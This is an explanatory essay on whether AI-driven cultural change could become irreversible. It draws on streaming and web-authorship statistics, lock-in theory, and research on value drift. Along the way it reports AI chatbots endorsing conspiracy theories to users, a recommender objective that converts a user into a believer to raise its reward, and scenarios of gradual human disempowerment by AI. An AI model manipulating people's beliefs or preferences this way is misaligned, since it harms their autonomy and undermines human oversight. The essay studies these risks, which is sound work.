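# Whether AI-driven cultural change could become irreversible

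## AI in culture and what "irreversible" would mean

AI-driven cultural change is a change in what a population does, likes, believes or values that happens because AI systems produce, select or pass on culture. Culture changes all the time without AI, and people have often reversed or outlived those changes. Some researchers now argue that AI-driven changes could become permanent. Judging that claim requires knowing what AI systems already do in culture and what "permanent" could mean for something as loose as a taste or a custom.

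People who study cultural evolution treat culture as a set of competing variants, which are different forms of a practice, belief, style or value, such as two spellings of a word or two opinions about whether a son should take over his father's farm. People come up with variants, learn them from one another and drop some in favour of others, so the mix in the population shifts over time. For anything that takes long practice, such as boat building or playing the fiddle, the key thing to track is the transmission chain, the succession of people who learn it from one another and teach it to others.

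Earlier technologies also changed how culture evolves. Gunpowder from China gave European armies a new variant, and the printing press changed how texts spread. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Culture* that intelligent machines are different because they change the variation, transmission and selection of culture all at once. Music generators add variants, chatbots pass them on, and recommendation algorithms strongly influence which ones people encounter.

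### How much of culture AI now handles

The best figures on how much AI content is being produced come from music, because the streaming service Deezer runs a detector on every track it receives. When it launched the tool in January 2025, it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Music Business Worldwide reports that this rose to 50,000 by that November and 75,000 by April 2026. Deezer's newsroom put the October 2026 figure at nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

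Fully AI-generated tracks draw between 1 and 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had manipulated the play counts. If that rate still held, genuine listening could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. So in the same month, AI accounted for roughly half of music production on the service but almost none of what people chose to hear.

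The low share partly reflects Deezer's own policy, not only listeners' choices, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Other services may look different, and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), published that November, offers a hint that they do. Of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In the accompanying poll of eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. These figures come from different groups, and one track is a low threshold, but many listeners evidently don't know that they have AI-generated music in their libraries. The tool that keeps AI music away from Deezer's listeners is itself an AI system, so AI is also involved in selecting music.

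In August 2026, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center published an estimate of how much web text shows signs of AI authorship. Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reports the headline result, and the Japanese media blog kaztaira (2026), in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*, gives the details. Pew ran a classifier over about 490,000 English web pages that the archive Common Crawl had saved across five years. In a sample from July 2026, 9.6 percent showed signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages that first appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35 percent. For American university and government addresses, it was about 1 percent.

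The figures differ because 10 percent is a share of the whole web, while 35 percent is a share of new pages. Most of the web is still older than ChatGPT, and new pages change its overall makeup slowly. This matters for permanence because old pages don't vanish when new ones arrive, though they may become harder to find, which is a different problem. Page counts, like upload counts, measure what people published, not what anyone read.

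Transmission is harder to measure. In the Deezer poll, which Ipsos conducted with 9,000 people, 25 percent used AI every day and 49 percent at least weekly, up 7 and 13 points in a year. Some of that use is learning, as when a person asks a chatbot how to write a condolence letter or what a proverb means, which they would once have asked a relative. Much of it is presumably routine work such as spreadsheets. According to kaztaira, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported in June 2026 that bots now generate more web traffic than humans do, partly because of AI agents. A bot that fetches a page has no tastes, but people who publish on the web increasingly have a reason to write for bots.

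### The argument from human hosts

These figures do not yet show whether the changes will last. The fullest argument that they might is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a version of which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any AI system staging a coup, because machines become the more competitive choice for one task after another.

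A cultural variant, such as a recipe, a craft or a way of settling disputes, lasts only as long as somebody copies it, and until now people have done the copying. Variants that helped their users tended to spread because the communities that had them did well. Harmful variants spread too, some of them very far, but a custom that badly undermined its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues describe this limit on the damage as a guardrail that has kept culture tolerable for people so far, though they acknowledge that it is not a good one.

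Earlier technologies kept the guardrail in place. The printing press multiplied books, but people still had to write them, read them and care enough to reprint them. The authors see AI as the first technology that could replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture, including that of the audience. Where that happens, a cultural variant can spread without human hosts because AI systems easily parse it, easily pass it on or benefit from it, and its effects on people matter less to whether it spreads.

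Their example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in systems from other companies. The authors suggest that this cultural variant persisted partly because machines reproduce it readily.

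These changes can continue without anyone wanting them. AI companions and tutors supply patience and affection, which people give sparingly, and their output is cheap and tailored to each customer. As more talk and entertainment runs through AI systems, avoiding them becomes harder, much as it is hard to deal with a court without a lawyer. Societies also took years to grow wary of spam and addictive games. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned wariness "cultural antibodies" and argue that if cultural variants evolve faster, people have less time to develop them.

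*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but no longer matters much. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures of North America, which have better tools and wider reach than before but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, culture runs mostly between machines, too fast or too strange for people to follow, and people may even become a resource in contests they don't understand.

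The paper's abstract uses the phrase "effectively irreversible" to describe the loss of human influence over all the large systems together. The reasoning depends on how these systems affect one another. A public that disliked where its culture was going would ordinarily vote, strike, boycott or stop paying. Those acts work because states need taxpayers and firms need workers and customers. If that need disappeared, the public would have nothing to bargain with. The paper's conclusion is more guarded, describing this as "potentially" leading to a point where recovery is impossible.

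This argument is about mechanisms, with examples to illustrate them. It includes no estimate of how likely the outcome is or how long it would take. It seems to depend mostly on three of its steps.

One claim is that AI can take over every role. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this by measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people. By that measure, at least 97 percent of listening on Deezer still goes to human music, if AI-assisted songs count as human. AI's share of production has grown a great deal but its share of consumption very little, and the limit Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on both.

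It is doubtful that culture could stop depending on human hosts while the economy stays as it is. As long as human customers pay for the servers, a cultural variant that ruins those customers also loses its funding, so the old check on harmful culture survives in commercial form. The cultural argument depends on the economic one, in which people lose their wages and with them their purchasing power. This is probably consistent with the paper, which argues that the systems are interdependent, but it makes culture by itself less reason for alarm than the three systems together.

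The Sydney persona is evidence both for and against irreversibility. It survived without human hosts, but humans continued to select against it. AI companies noticed the persona, didn't like it, and now usually adjust their products so that it doesn't emerge.

### Losing variants and losing the capacity to steer

People discussing AI and culture often conflate two claims that need different evidence. One is that particular cultural variants, such as a dialect, a way of writing letters, or a trade, will disappear. The other is that people will lose the capacity to steer culture at all, so that even a large majority who wanted something back couldn't get it.

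A society can lose cultural variants without losing the power to steer its culture, and vice versa. A town that stops holding its harvest dance because the young people prefer the cinema has lost a variant, but it can still decide to start again next year. In the Indigenous comparison, communities have a great deal of living practice but little say over the surrounding society. Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about steering. Even a sound study finding that essays are growing more alike is evidence about variants, and it supports their conclusion only if the sameness also makes it harder for people to change course.

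Steering can be judged by whether complaints still have effects, and on Deezer they currently do. In a 2025 poll, 45 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music, and in October 2026 Wendel announced that a switch for doing so would arrive before the end of the year. This is an ordinary case of a company responding to its paying customers, but that mechanism should fail if the argument from human hosts is right.

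Most lost cultural variants can be restored as long as someone is able to restore them. If people lost the capacity to steer cultural change, many changes that are now merely inconvenient to undo would therefore become permanent at the same time.

### Definitions of lock-in

Researchers who have studied permanence most closely use the term lock-in for a state, or a range of outcomes, that a society is very unlikely to leave once it has entered. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for judging whether cultural change is irreversible.

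*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) says that a feature of the world locks in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Values lock in when all the powerful actors hold values from a narrow subset of those once available and are very unlikely to adopt others. The definition allows the world to keep changing after lock-in.

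The philosopher William MacAskill calls that the best definition he knows but still finds the word awkward. "Locked in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, he writes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. But in the cases that worry him most, rulers could change course at any time and never do. It is also hard to say what has to stay the same. A loose standard would include cases that clearly aren't lock-in, while a strict one would leave out a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, which changes constantly within a narrow range. Some events also have important lasting effects without making any particular state permanent. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligent AI, its government might later change dramatically, but it would still have mattered which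 country it was.

MacAskill concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp threshold. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on early events and not only on present merits. His own term, "persistent path-dependence", covers effects that could easily have failed to happen, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good one should expect the future to be. He expects a good deal of it this century, partly because AI might end the turnover of generations. He also describes how a government secure in power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it implies that a change could become irreversible well before it looked permanent.

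The economist Robin Hanson had already doubted much of this when reviewing MacAskill's earlier book. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that something immortal can still fail to keep its values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and software rots even though it doesn't age. He also thinks MacAskill mixes up two routes to stable values. A single power with fixed values might take over and forbid any departure from them, or competition among many parties might, in a stable world, settle on whichever values compete best. Hanson is sceptical of the takeover. He grants that competition may bring values together in the long run, but guesses that this would happen much faster if people set up central bodies to regulate competition, which is roughly what MacAskill wanted to do to keep options open.

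Finnveden and colleagues partly answer Hanson's point about drift. An institution worried about its AI systems changing their values could store the originals in many places, protect them with error-correcting codes, and start up an unaltered copy to rule on any hard question. It could also ask many copies and take the majority view. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Wei Dai, commenting on their summary, warned that an AI civilisation might abandon its founding value because of an argument that exploits a flaw in its own reasoning, and that nobody knows how to build a filter against such arguments. Finnveden broadly agreed.

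All these safeguards assume that somebody wants to hold culture in place, but nobody is trying to do that for most AI-driven cultural change. For example, nobody is using error-correcting codes to preserve the prose style of chatbots. Hanson's doubts therefore apply more strongly to these changes than to a determined world government. Of his two routes, competition is the more relevant. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same route, except that in their account culture no longer needs human hosts.

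Predictability in the short term may also be a poor guide to whether a culture is locked in. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues that AI models are getting better at describing the current state of a culture but worse at forecasting where it will go, because the models used to measure culture now also influence it. If this is right, uncertainty about culture is currently rising, which seems like the opposite of lock-in. But that may not mean much for the long run. MacAskill compares the situation to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, even though the ball always ends up in a single slot.

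The bigger problem is the timescale. Finnveden and colleagues consider millions or even trillions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by someone starting a research group on lock-in, gives a definition that fits culture better: a feature of the world (typically a negative element of human culture) that stays stable for centuries or longer. Even that is too coarse for a craft that only three old people know. The craft could be lost by 2040 while the long-run future stayed as uncertain as ever, and that would not be lock-in on anybody's definition.

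### From fashion to the last copy

Changes to single practices vary in how easily they can be reversed. The mildest disappear through ordinary turnover, as newcomers fail to adopt them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a laboratory case from 2022 in which people managed to imitate an unintuitive but better solution that an AI system had produced, but later learners did not adopt it. However, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports, from another experiment and a simulation, that human groups can keep a machine's strategy when, among other things, they can learn it easily and can see that it works better.

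Other changes last until someone takes on the work and expense of reversing them. A country can change the side of the road it drives on, but everyone has to switch at the same time, and until then each driver has good reason to stay on the current side. Nothing has been lost in such a case, because everyone still knows what driving on the other side would involve.

Recovery is harder when the transmission chain breaks, because people can then bring a practice back only by imitating the original from whatever it left behind. Dancers who reconstruct a dance from written notation and a couple of photographs may produce a fine dance, but nobody who learned it in the old way is left to tell them what they are doing wrong. The records hold little of the tacit knowledge that people pick up by practising beside a skilled person and find hard to write down. Whether this counts as recovery depends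 partly on what one wanted the dance for.

A loss is completely irreversible only at the far end of the scale, where no one knows the practice and no record of it exists. Elsewhere, irreversibility is a matter of degree, and the degree can change. Better recording moves losses back towards the middle of the scale, and AI may help with this. Finnveden and colleagues note that people first preserved information by word of mouth, which inevitably corrupted it, then by writing, which captures rather little, and that advanced AI could preserve entire minds. They worry that AI could also freeze values, but it would make it much harder to lose the last copy of anything that had been recorded.

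### Three conditions of recovery

A test for whether people can get something back has to work for a song form as well as for a political value. The test used here is not taken from any of the works above. Recovery requires *survival* (a copy exists in people or in records), *motive* (someone wants the thing back) and *means* (those who want it can learn it and spread it despite competition from whatever replaced it). A change is irreversible when at least one of these conditions has failed and there is no good reason to expect that condition to be met again.

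Sorted this way, the arguments concern different failures. Kulveit and colleagues describe a failure of means. In their milder scenario, human culture is thriving and people may well resent its loss of influence, but they have no leverage left. In one of MacAskill's scenarios, the motive for reversal is missing because a regime designs its future citizens to approve of the regime. Even good archives would hardly matter if those citizens were content. A drift in values would work in a similar way without a designer if people came to approve of it by their new values, and it is an open question whether they could notice. Survival fails when the last fluent practitioner dies unrecorded, which can happen without AI.

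Suppose a language has a few hundred speakers left, nearly all of them over sixty, because a generation ago parents began raising their children in the national language. Their choice was sensible, since speaking the national language got the children jobs.

A language that still has fluent speakers, and perhaps a dictionary and some recordings of old men telling stories, is less safe than it looks. The recordings don't show how people tease a cousin or hush a baby, and only the speakers know those parts of the language. Each time a speaker dies, a little more of the language goes from being hard to restore to being restorable only by imitation.

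Some grandchildren wish they could speak the language their grandparents dropped. But that wish is a weaker motive than wanting to use the language every day at home, and their grandparents' reasons for dropping it still apply.

The main difficulty in reviving a language is finding the means. Learning it takes years and requires teachers, who are old. A language is also useful only if other people use it, so the first few hundred learners need support because they gain little from their effort until more people join them. Communities have managed this. Modern Hebrew came back into daily speech after many centuries in which it was nobody's mother tongue, but it had an enormous literature and people who had never stopped reading it.

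AI could shift each of these conditions, and not always in the same direction. Learners could practice at any hour with a speech model built from the recordings, which would ease the shortage of teachers. But with only forty hours of old men's stories as data, the model would have to fill gaps in the language, probably with patterns from larger languages. If its output then got into the teaching materials, later learners would have trouble telling which forms the speakers had used and which the model had generated. Cheap translation might let families keep the small language at home without being at a disadvantage at work. It might equally remove the last practical reason to learn the language, once a grandchild can understand a grandmother through an earpiece.

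## Whether a changed population can judge its own drift

People may not notice a change in values as a loss, the way they notice the loss of a language. A grandchild who can't follow her grandmother's stories knows there is a language she doesn't speak, but people who come to care less about privacy, or about nursing their parents at home, may feel only that they have got over an old worry. A self-endorsing change is a change in values that people approve of, once they have undergone it, by their new values. Such a change may remove their motive to restore the old value, even where it survives in books and they have the means to spread it again.

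Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls this the reflexivity problem. People notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop counting. A shift in culture is harder to notice, Sahoo argues, because it also shifts the preferences by which people would judge it, so they experience it as a change in what they want. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People judge their culture by their values.
2. Culture forms those values.
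3. AI systems are changing the culture.
4. So the changed population will judge the change by values that the change produced, and will approve.
5. So nobody will try to reverse it.

Sahoo calls the end point "memetic capture". AI systems displace the ways in which communities make, select, pass on and argue about culture, the culture stops mainly serving people, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened. The idea is hard to test because this failure to recognise the change is part of the definition. A population that complains is not yet captured, but a contented one may or may not be. Sahoo concludes that regulators have to act before companies deploy such systems, because boycotts, consultations and elections all depend on somebody objecting.

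### The premises one at a time

The first premise is mostly right, but people also judge their lives by pain, exhaustion and loneliness, which culture influences but cannot fully control. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that culture both shapes and reflects preferences. Their example is the modern Western idea of individual freedom, which many earlier societies would have found wrong or incomprehensible. They still think it is possible to study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. If they are right, a population that approves of its new way of life could still discover that its members sleep badly and have few friends.

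Culture forms people's values, but it can change some without changing others. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. These layers often conflict. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one; philosophers call the second desire higher-order. If a technology changes how people spend their evenings but not how they think evenings should be spent, the result is regret, which is common among people stuck using products they dislike.

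AI systems are certainly changing what people read and hear, but it is less clear whether they are changing people's values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one cluster of about 50 cases, users had sent AI-drafted messages to partners and relatives, and many regretted it immediately ("it wasn't me"). In another cluster of similar size, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and most of them continued to believe those theories.

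The numbers are tiny, and the researchers found the cases by searching for problems. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if the reflexivity problem is real but partial. Most people whose beliefs about the world had changed could not see the change, whereas those who had acted out of character recognized it because their old standards were intact.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, but they could study only single conversations, which wouldn't reveal a shift in values over ten years. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to mislead them or take decisions out of their hands, so approval at the time is a poor guide to whether an influence is harmful.

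The weakest step is the inference that if people approve of a change, nobody will try to reverse it. That would require nearly everyone's values to shift together and leave no memory or record from which anyone could object. If 95 percent of people approve of a change, 5 percent still don't, and they may pass their views on to their children. Old novels would also show characters going to great trouble over things that readers have stopped caring about, assuming that later material hasn't contaminated the record.

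Sahoo's argument doesn't require that nobody regrets the loss. Recovery can fail for lack of motive when a few people mildly regret it and the rest are busy. Self-endorsement is better understood as weakening the motive by degrees, so it matters a good deal how strongly the remaining objectors feel and whether anyone listens to them.

### The symmetry objection

In 1833 the British Parliament passed an Act abolishing slavery in most of the empire. Almost everyone in Britain now approves, judging by values that abolition and the campaign for it helped to form. The numbered argument works just as well with the abolitionists in place of the AI systems. Later approval therefore can't show whether a change corrupted its judges or was progress, because both abolition and successful indoctrination lead to such approval.

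So a changed population's endorsement of AI-driven drift doesn't prove that the drift was good or bad. This seriously weakens both the argument that the drift is bad merely because the people it shapes will like it and the argument that we can dismiss the worry because future people will be happy with what they have.

It may help to ask who wanted the change before it happened. Abolition, for example, had support from existing values, because enslaved people had always objected to slavery and campaigners appealed to Christian and legal principles that many of their opponents professed. The case for a change is weaker if the only people who endorse it are those whose values it shaped. But this standard also counts against any improvement that nobody had thought of beforehand.

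Judgments made beforehand may also be unreliable. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people what they could not otherwise have learned and also change what they care about. In her best-known example, a person can't work out in advance what having a first child will be worth to her, and afterwards she judges it with different priorities. Someone who predicts today that a life spent among AI companions would be hollow is in the same position as the person without a child. The prediction may be correct, but neither it nor the judgment of people who grew up with the companions has special authority.

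Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young man who tries to keep authority over his later self. He is a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but expects to grow conservative with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to.

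For a whole population, a court, a trust or an archive could play the wife's role, as long as the change had not affected it and it could act on the old instructions. But most readers side with the young Russian because they like his ideals. If he had been a young reactionary afraid of becoming liberal, they would want his wife to tear up the document. The story therefore shows how a past value might stay in force, but it doesn't settle whether it should.

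Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and expected future selves, rather than treating one self as the judge. Applied to a population, this would give the values of the dead some continuing influence. However, averaging doesn't determine how much weight each self should get. And if the values of future selves count, a technology that can determine what they will want can also skew the average.

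Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord addressed a different mistake, preferring the present state of things because it is the present state. Under the reversal test they published in 2006, someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity must also consider decreasing it. If that seems bad too, she should explain why the current level is best. For example, a person who dreads a decline in concern for privacy should ask whether she would welcome a rise. If not, she may just be used to things as they are.

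A changed population could run this test on itself, which makes it more useful here than an appeal to what an earlier generation thought. But Bostrom and Ord developed it for traits such as intelligence, and values are different. Part of caring about privacy to a certain degree is thinking that people who care less are careless and people who care more are paranoid. Nearly every value would therefore fail the test, and it seems odd to call all of them biases.

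### Judging how the change came about

If neither the earlier nor the later population can be the judge, one can examine how the preferences changed instead of what they became. Jon Elster did something like this in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what is available through a process that the person neither controls nor notices. He distinguished them from preferences that people acquire by learning, as when someone who has lived in both the country and the city comes to prefer the city.

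The two differ when the lost option returns. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch, while the person who has tried both kinds of life would stay in the city. So the preferences that look most suspect are also the ones most likely to reverse. If a town loses its last music venue, people may lose interest in concerts because they can no longer go to them. They may say that they never cared much for concerts, and then queue when a new venue opens. Elster's idea covers only part of the AI case, however, because AI mostly adds options, and people may drop the old ones while they are still available.

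Under John Christman's 1991 historical test of autonomy, a desire is roughly a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and the process that formed the desire must not have disabled that reflection. Suppose a woman learns that her enthusiasm for a political cause came from a companion app that its makers had tuned to keep her talking. Years later, she can ask whether she minds, but the app helped form the judgment she uses to answer. If it also taught her not to mind manipulation, the result depends on whether it disabled her reflection, and someone has to decide what counts as disabling.

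Similar standards appear in recent writing about AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes human flourishing from the satisfaction of preferences that a system has induced, and asks whether people have real options, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their goals. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers whether an AI system should adapt when a user's moral preferences shift. Ideally, the system should adapt if the user has been working out what she thinks, but perhaps not if she gave her later answers less thought.

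Such tests are attractive because they depend on facts. People who disagree about the result of a change can still agree on whether a company hid the alternatives or made leaving difficult. This answers only part of the symmetry objection. In the United States, abolition came through a civil war and a constitutional amendment, over the resistance of slaveholders whose descendants mostly came to accept it under the new order. A test of the process alone would rate that change poorly. Some cultures also value reflection and free exit more than others do, and people could drift away from those values too.

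Process tests are therefore weak evidence that a change was good, but better evidence about whether people can undo it, because a society with real alternatives, practical ways to opt out and the habit of revising its aims has kept much of what it would need to recover.

### AI systems that shape the preferences they serve

The same difficulty appears in the mathematics of AI design. Engineers usually train a system to satisfy a fixed set of preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person whose preferences can change, including in response to the system's actions. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more.

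Suppose the designers score each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, roughly as a recommender system does when it maximises clicks over time. The first conspiracy video scores −100. By the second, Bob is a believer, and each further video scores +100. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him and keep showing him the videos.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one and will pull him back if he loses the belief. Retraining the system on his current wishes may not help, since a believer asks for more of the same.

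Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Each either permitted influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every possible version of Bob would find it at least as good as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

They also point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome. For instance, the first Bob could be an addict who dreads treatment, and the second could be Bob in recovery. We can't tell from the numbers which Bob to believe. This is a formal version of the symmetry objection, and it arises even though the model assumes complete knowledge of what both Bobs want.

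Kanwal and Tran address this problem by proposing limits on how a system may change people. The system should not set a person's layers of preference against each other or add to factual errors, and it should keep more options open when it is unsure what someone wants. The person should also endorse the whole path afterwards, judging by the preferences she has at the end, but a system that had changed her thoroughly enough would pass this last test.

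Their cap on influence doesn't have this flaw, because it doesn't depend on the person's approval. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some reference policy, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor, and limits how fast and how far the two can diverge. But once AI is everywhere, it becomes hard to say what anyone would have wanted without it. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. Under a strict cap, for example, a chatbot in Britain in 1820 could have done little to change slaveholders' opinions.

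Keeping people's values fixed also carries a risk, because they may fall behind as society changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people who each have an assistant that keeps a running average of their past values and pulls them towards it, while the values that suit the surrounding society drift steadily. A single user ends up lagging this drift by (α + λ) / (λw) time steps, where α is the strength of the pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates and w is how fast the person learns from society. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the pull.

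Users in this model keep trusting the assistant because it agrees with them, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The model assumes that some set of values is right for each moment, but nobody knows which values those are in a real society. Still, the model describes another way people could lose the motive for change: they approve of their values because a helpful machine keeps reminding them what they used to think.

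### How well people notice change

The largest body of evidence on whether people would notice a drift in values suggests that they are quick to perceive moral decline and bad at judging whether it has happened. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed, which pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. The year of the survey made no significant difference. In 59 other countries, with 354,120 respondents, the figure was 86 percent.

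The two psychologists then checked whether the decline had happened. They found 107 questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people had answered them between 1965 and 2020, and the answers had not become worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to biases in what information reaches people and in what they remember.

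However, the answers would also have stayed level if standards of respect had slipped at the same pace as behaviour, which is the kind of drift that worries Sahoo. This objection applies less to questions about acts, such as how often someone had carried a stranger's bags. People did see progress on a few specific matters, with 59 percent saying that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

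These results count against Sahoo's suggestion that cultural drift may never feel like a loss. Most people seem to feel a loss whatever happens. But people can't use a complaint that stays equally common for seventy years to detect when something has really gone wrong, and governments have good reason to discount it.

Research on nature finds the opposite error. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* recounts Daniel Pauly's 1995 observation that each generation of fisheries scientists measured change against the fish stocks at the start of their own careers. Fishermen do the same. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishermen recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally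 rare there.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of what people consider a normal state of the environment. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way, 55 showed older people with a higher baseline than younger people. For fisheries and other depleted resources, 22 of 23 did. The review counted the direction of effects but not their size, the studies averaged 2 out of 5 for quality, and about 80 percent of the measures came from groups such as fishers and farmers. The general pattern looks solid, but its strength is unknown, and it may not hold for values.

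The two errors may have a common source. PsyPost (2023) reports that in Mastroianni and Gilbert's work, people tended to perceive moral decline in the years after their birth but not in the years before it. The young fisherman likewise measures change from when he started fishing. If people measure change from the beginning of their own lives, every generation will find something to complain about in a century-long drift, but none will see all of it.

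Older people, who had the higher baselines among Soga and Gaston's respondents, can correct this while they are alive. But their memories are not a fixed standard. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* notes that a person's baseline can shift within their lifetime, and that people misjudge improvement as well as damage.

Official measurements can shift in the same way. To monitor AI's effect on culture, Sahoo proposes an index that includes the variety of AI output divided by the variety of human culture. If both fell by half, that ratio would stay the same. Sahoo acknowledges this danger and says the minimum acceptable value would then need recalibrating, which requires knowing how varied human culture used to be. For fisheries, Pauly proposed treating old anecdotes about catches as data. The equivalent for values would be surveys, diaries and sermons with dates on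 them.

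## Models and experiments on how conventions lock in and break

People can notice a change, dislike it and still fail to reverse it, because nobody gains by going first. This happens most easily with conventions, the practices that people follow because others follow them. Economists call it a network effect when a product or practice becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. The same effect makes leaving harder, since whoever leaves first loses the benefit of using what everyone else uses. Of the three conditions of recovery, this difficulty mostly affects the means.

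### Increasing returns and early luck

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each adopter as more people adopt it, either because of network effects or because its makers improve it with experience. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled two such technologies, A and B, competing for the same users. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

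Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with simple numbers. At the start, someone who prefers B gets a value of 10 from B and 8 from A, and every ten adoptions of either technology add 1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone picks A and its lead keeps growing.

Until that point, the lead changes at random, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. One side gets 21 ahead after an average of 441 arrivals (21 squared), so the contest is almost certain to end, but nobody can predict which side will win.

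In a second version, everyone has the same tastes. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions of A, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten adoptions of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A better for the next person, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 after the same number.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that anyone who owned B could foresee this, sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology and that people didn't look ahead. The objection is a good one for commercial products, but it offers less hope for old customs. A habit such as asking an uncle for advice has no owner to subsidize it, while AI products have owners who can afford to lose money for years.

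Lock-in also isn't inevitable in this kind of model. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption level off. The gains probably level off for many cultural practices too. A folk club, for example, needs a few dozen regulars but gains little if millions more people start playing folk music.

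In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the role of luck with a music website that offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 visitors. Some visitors chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Hits were bigger in these worlds and differed from one to the next. "Lockdown", by a band called 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose alone, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

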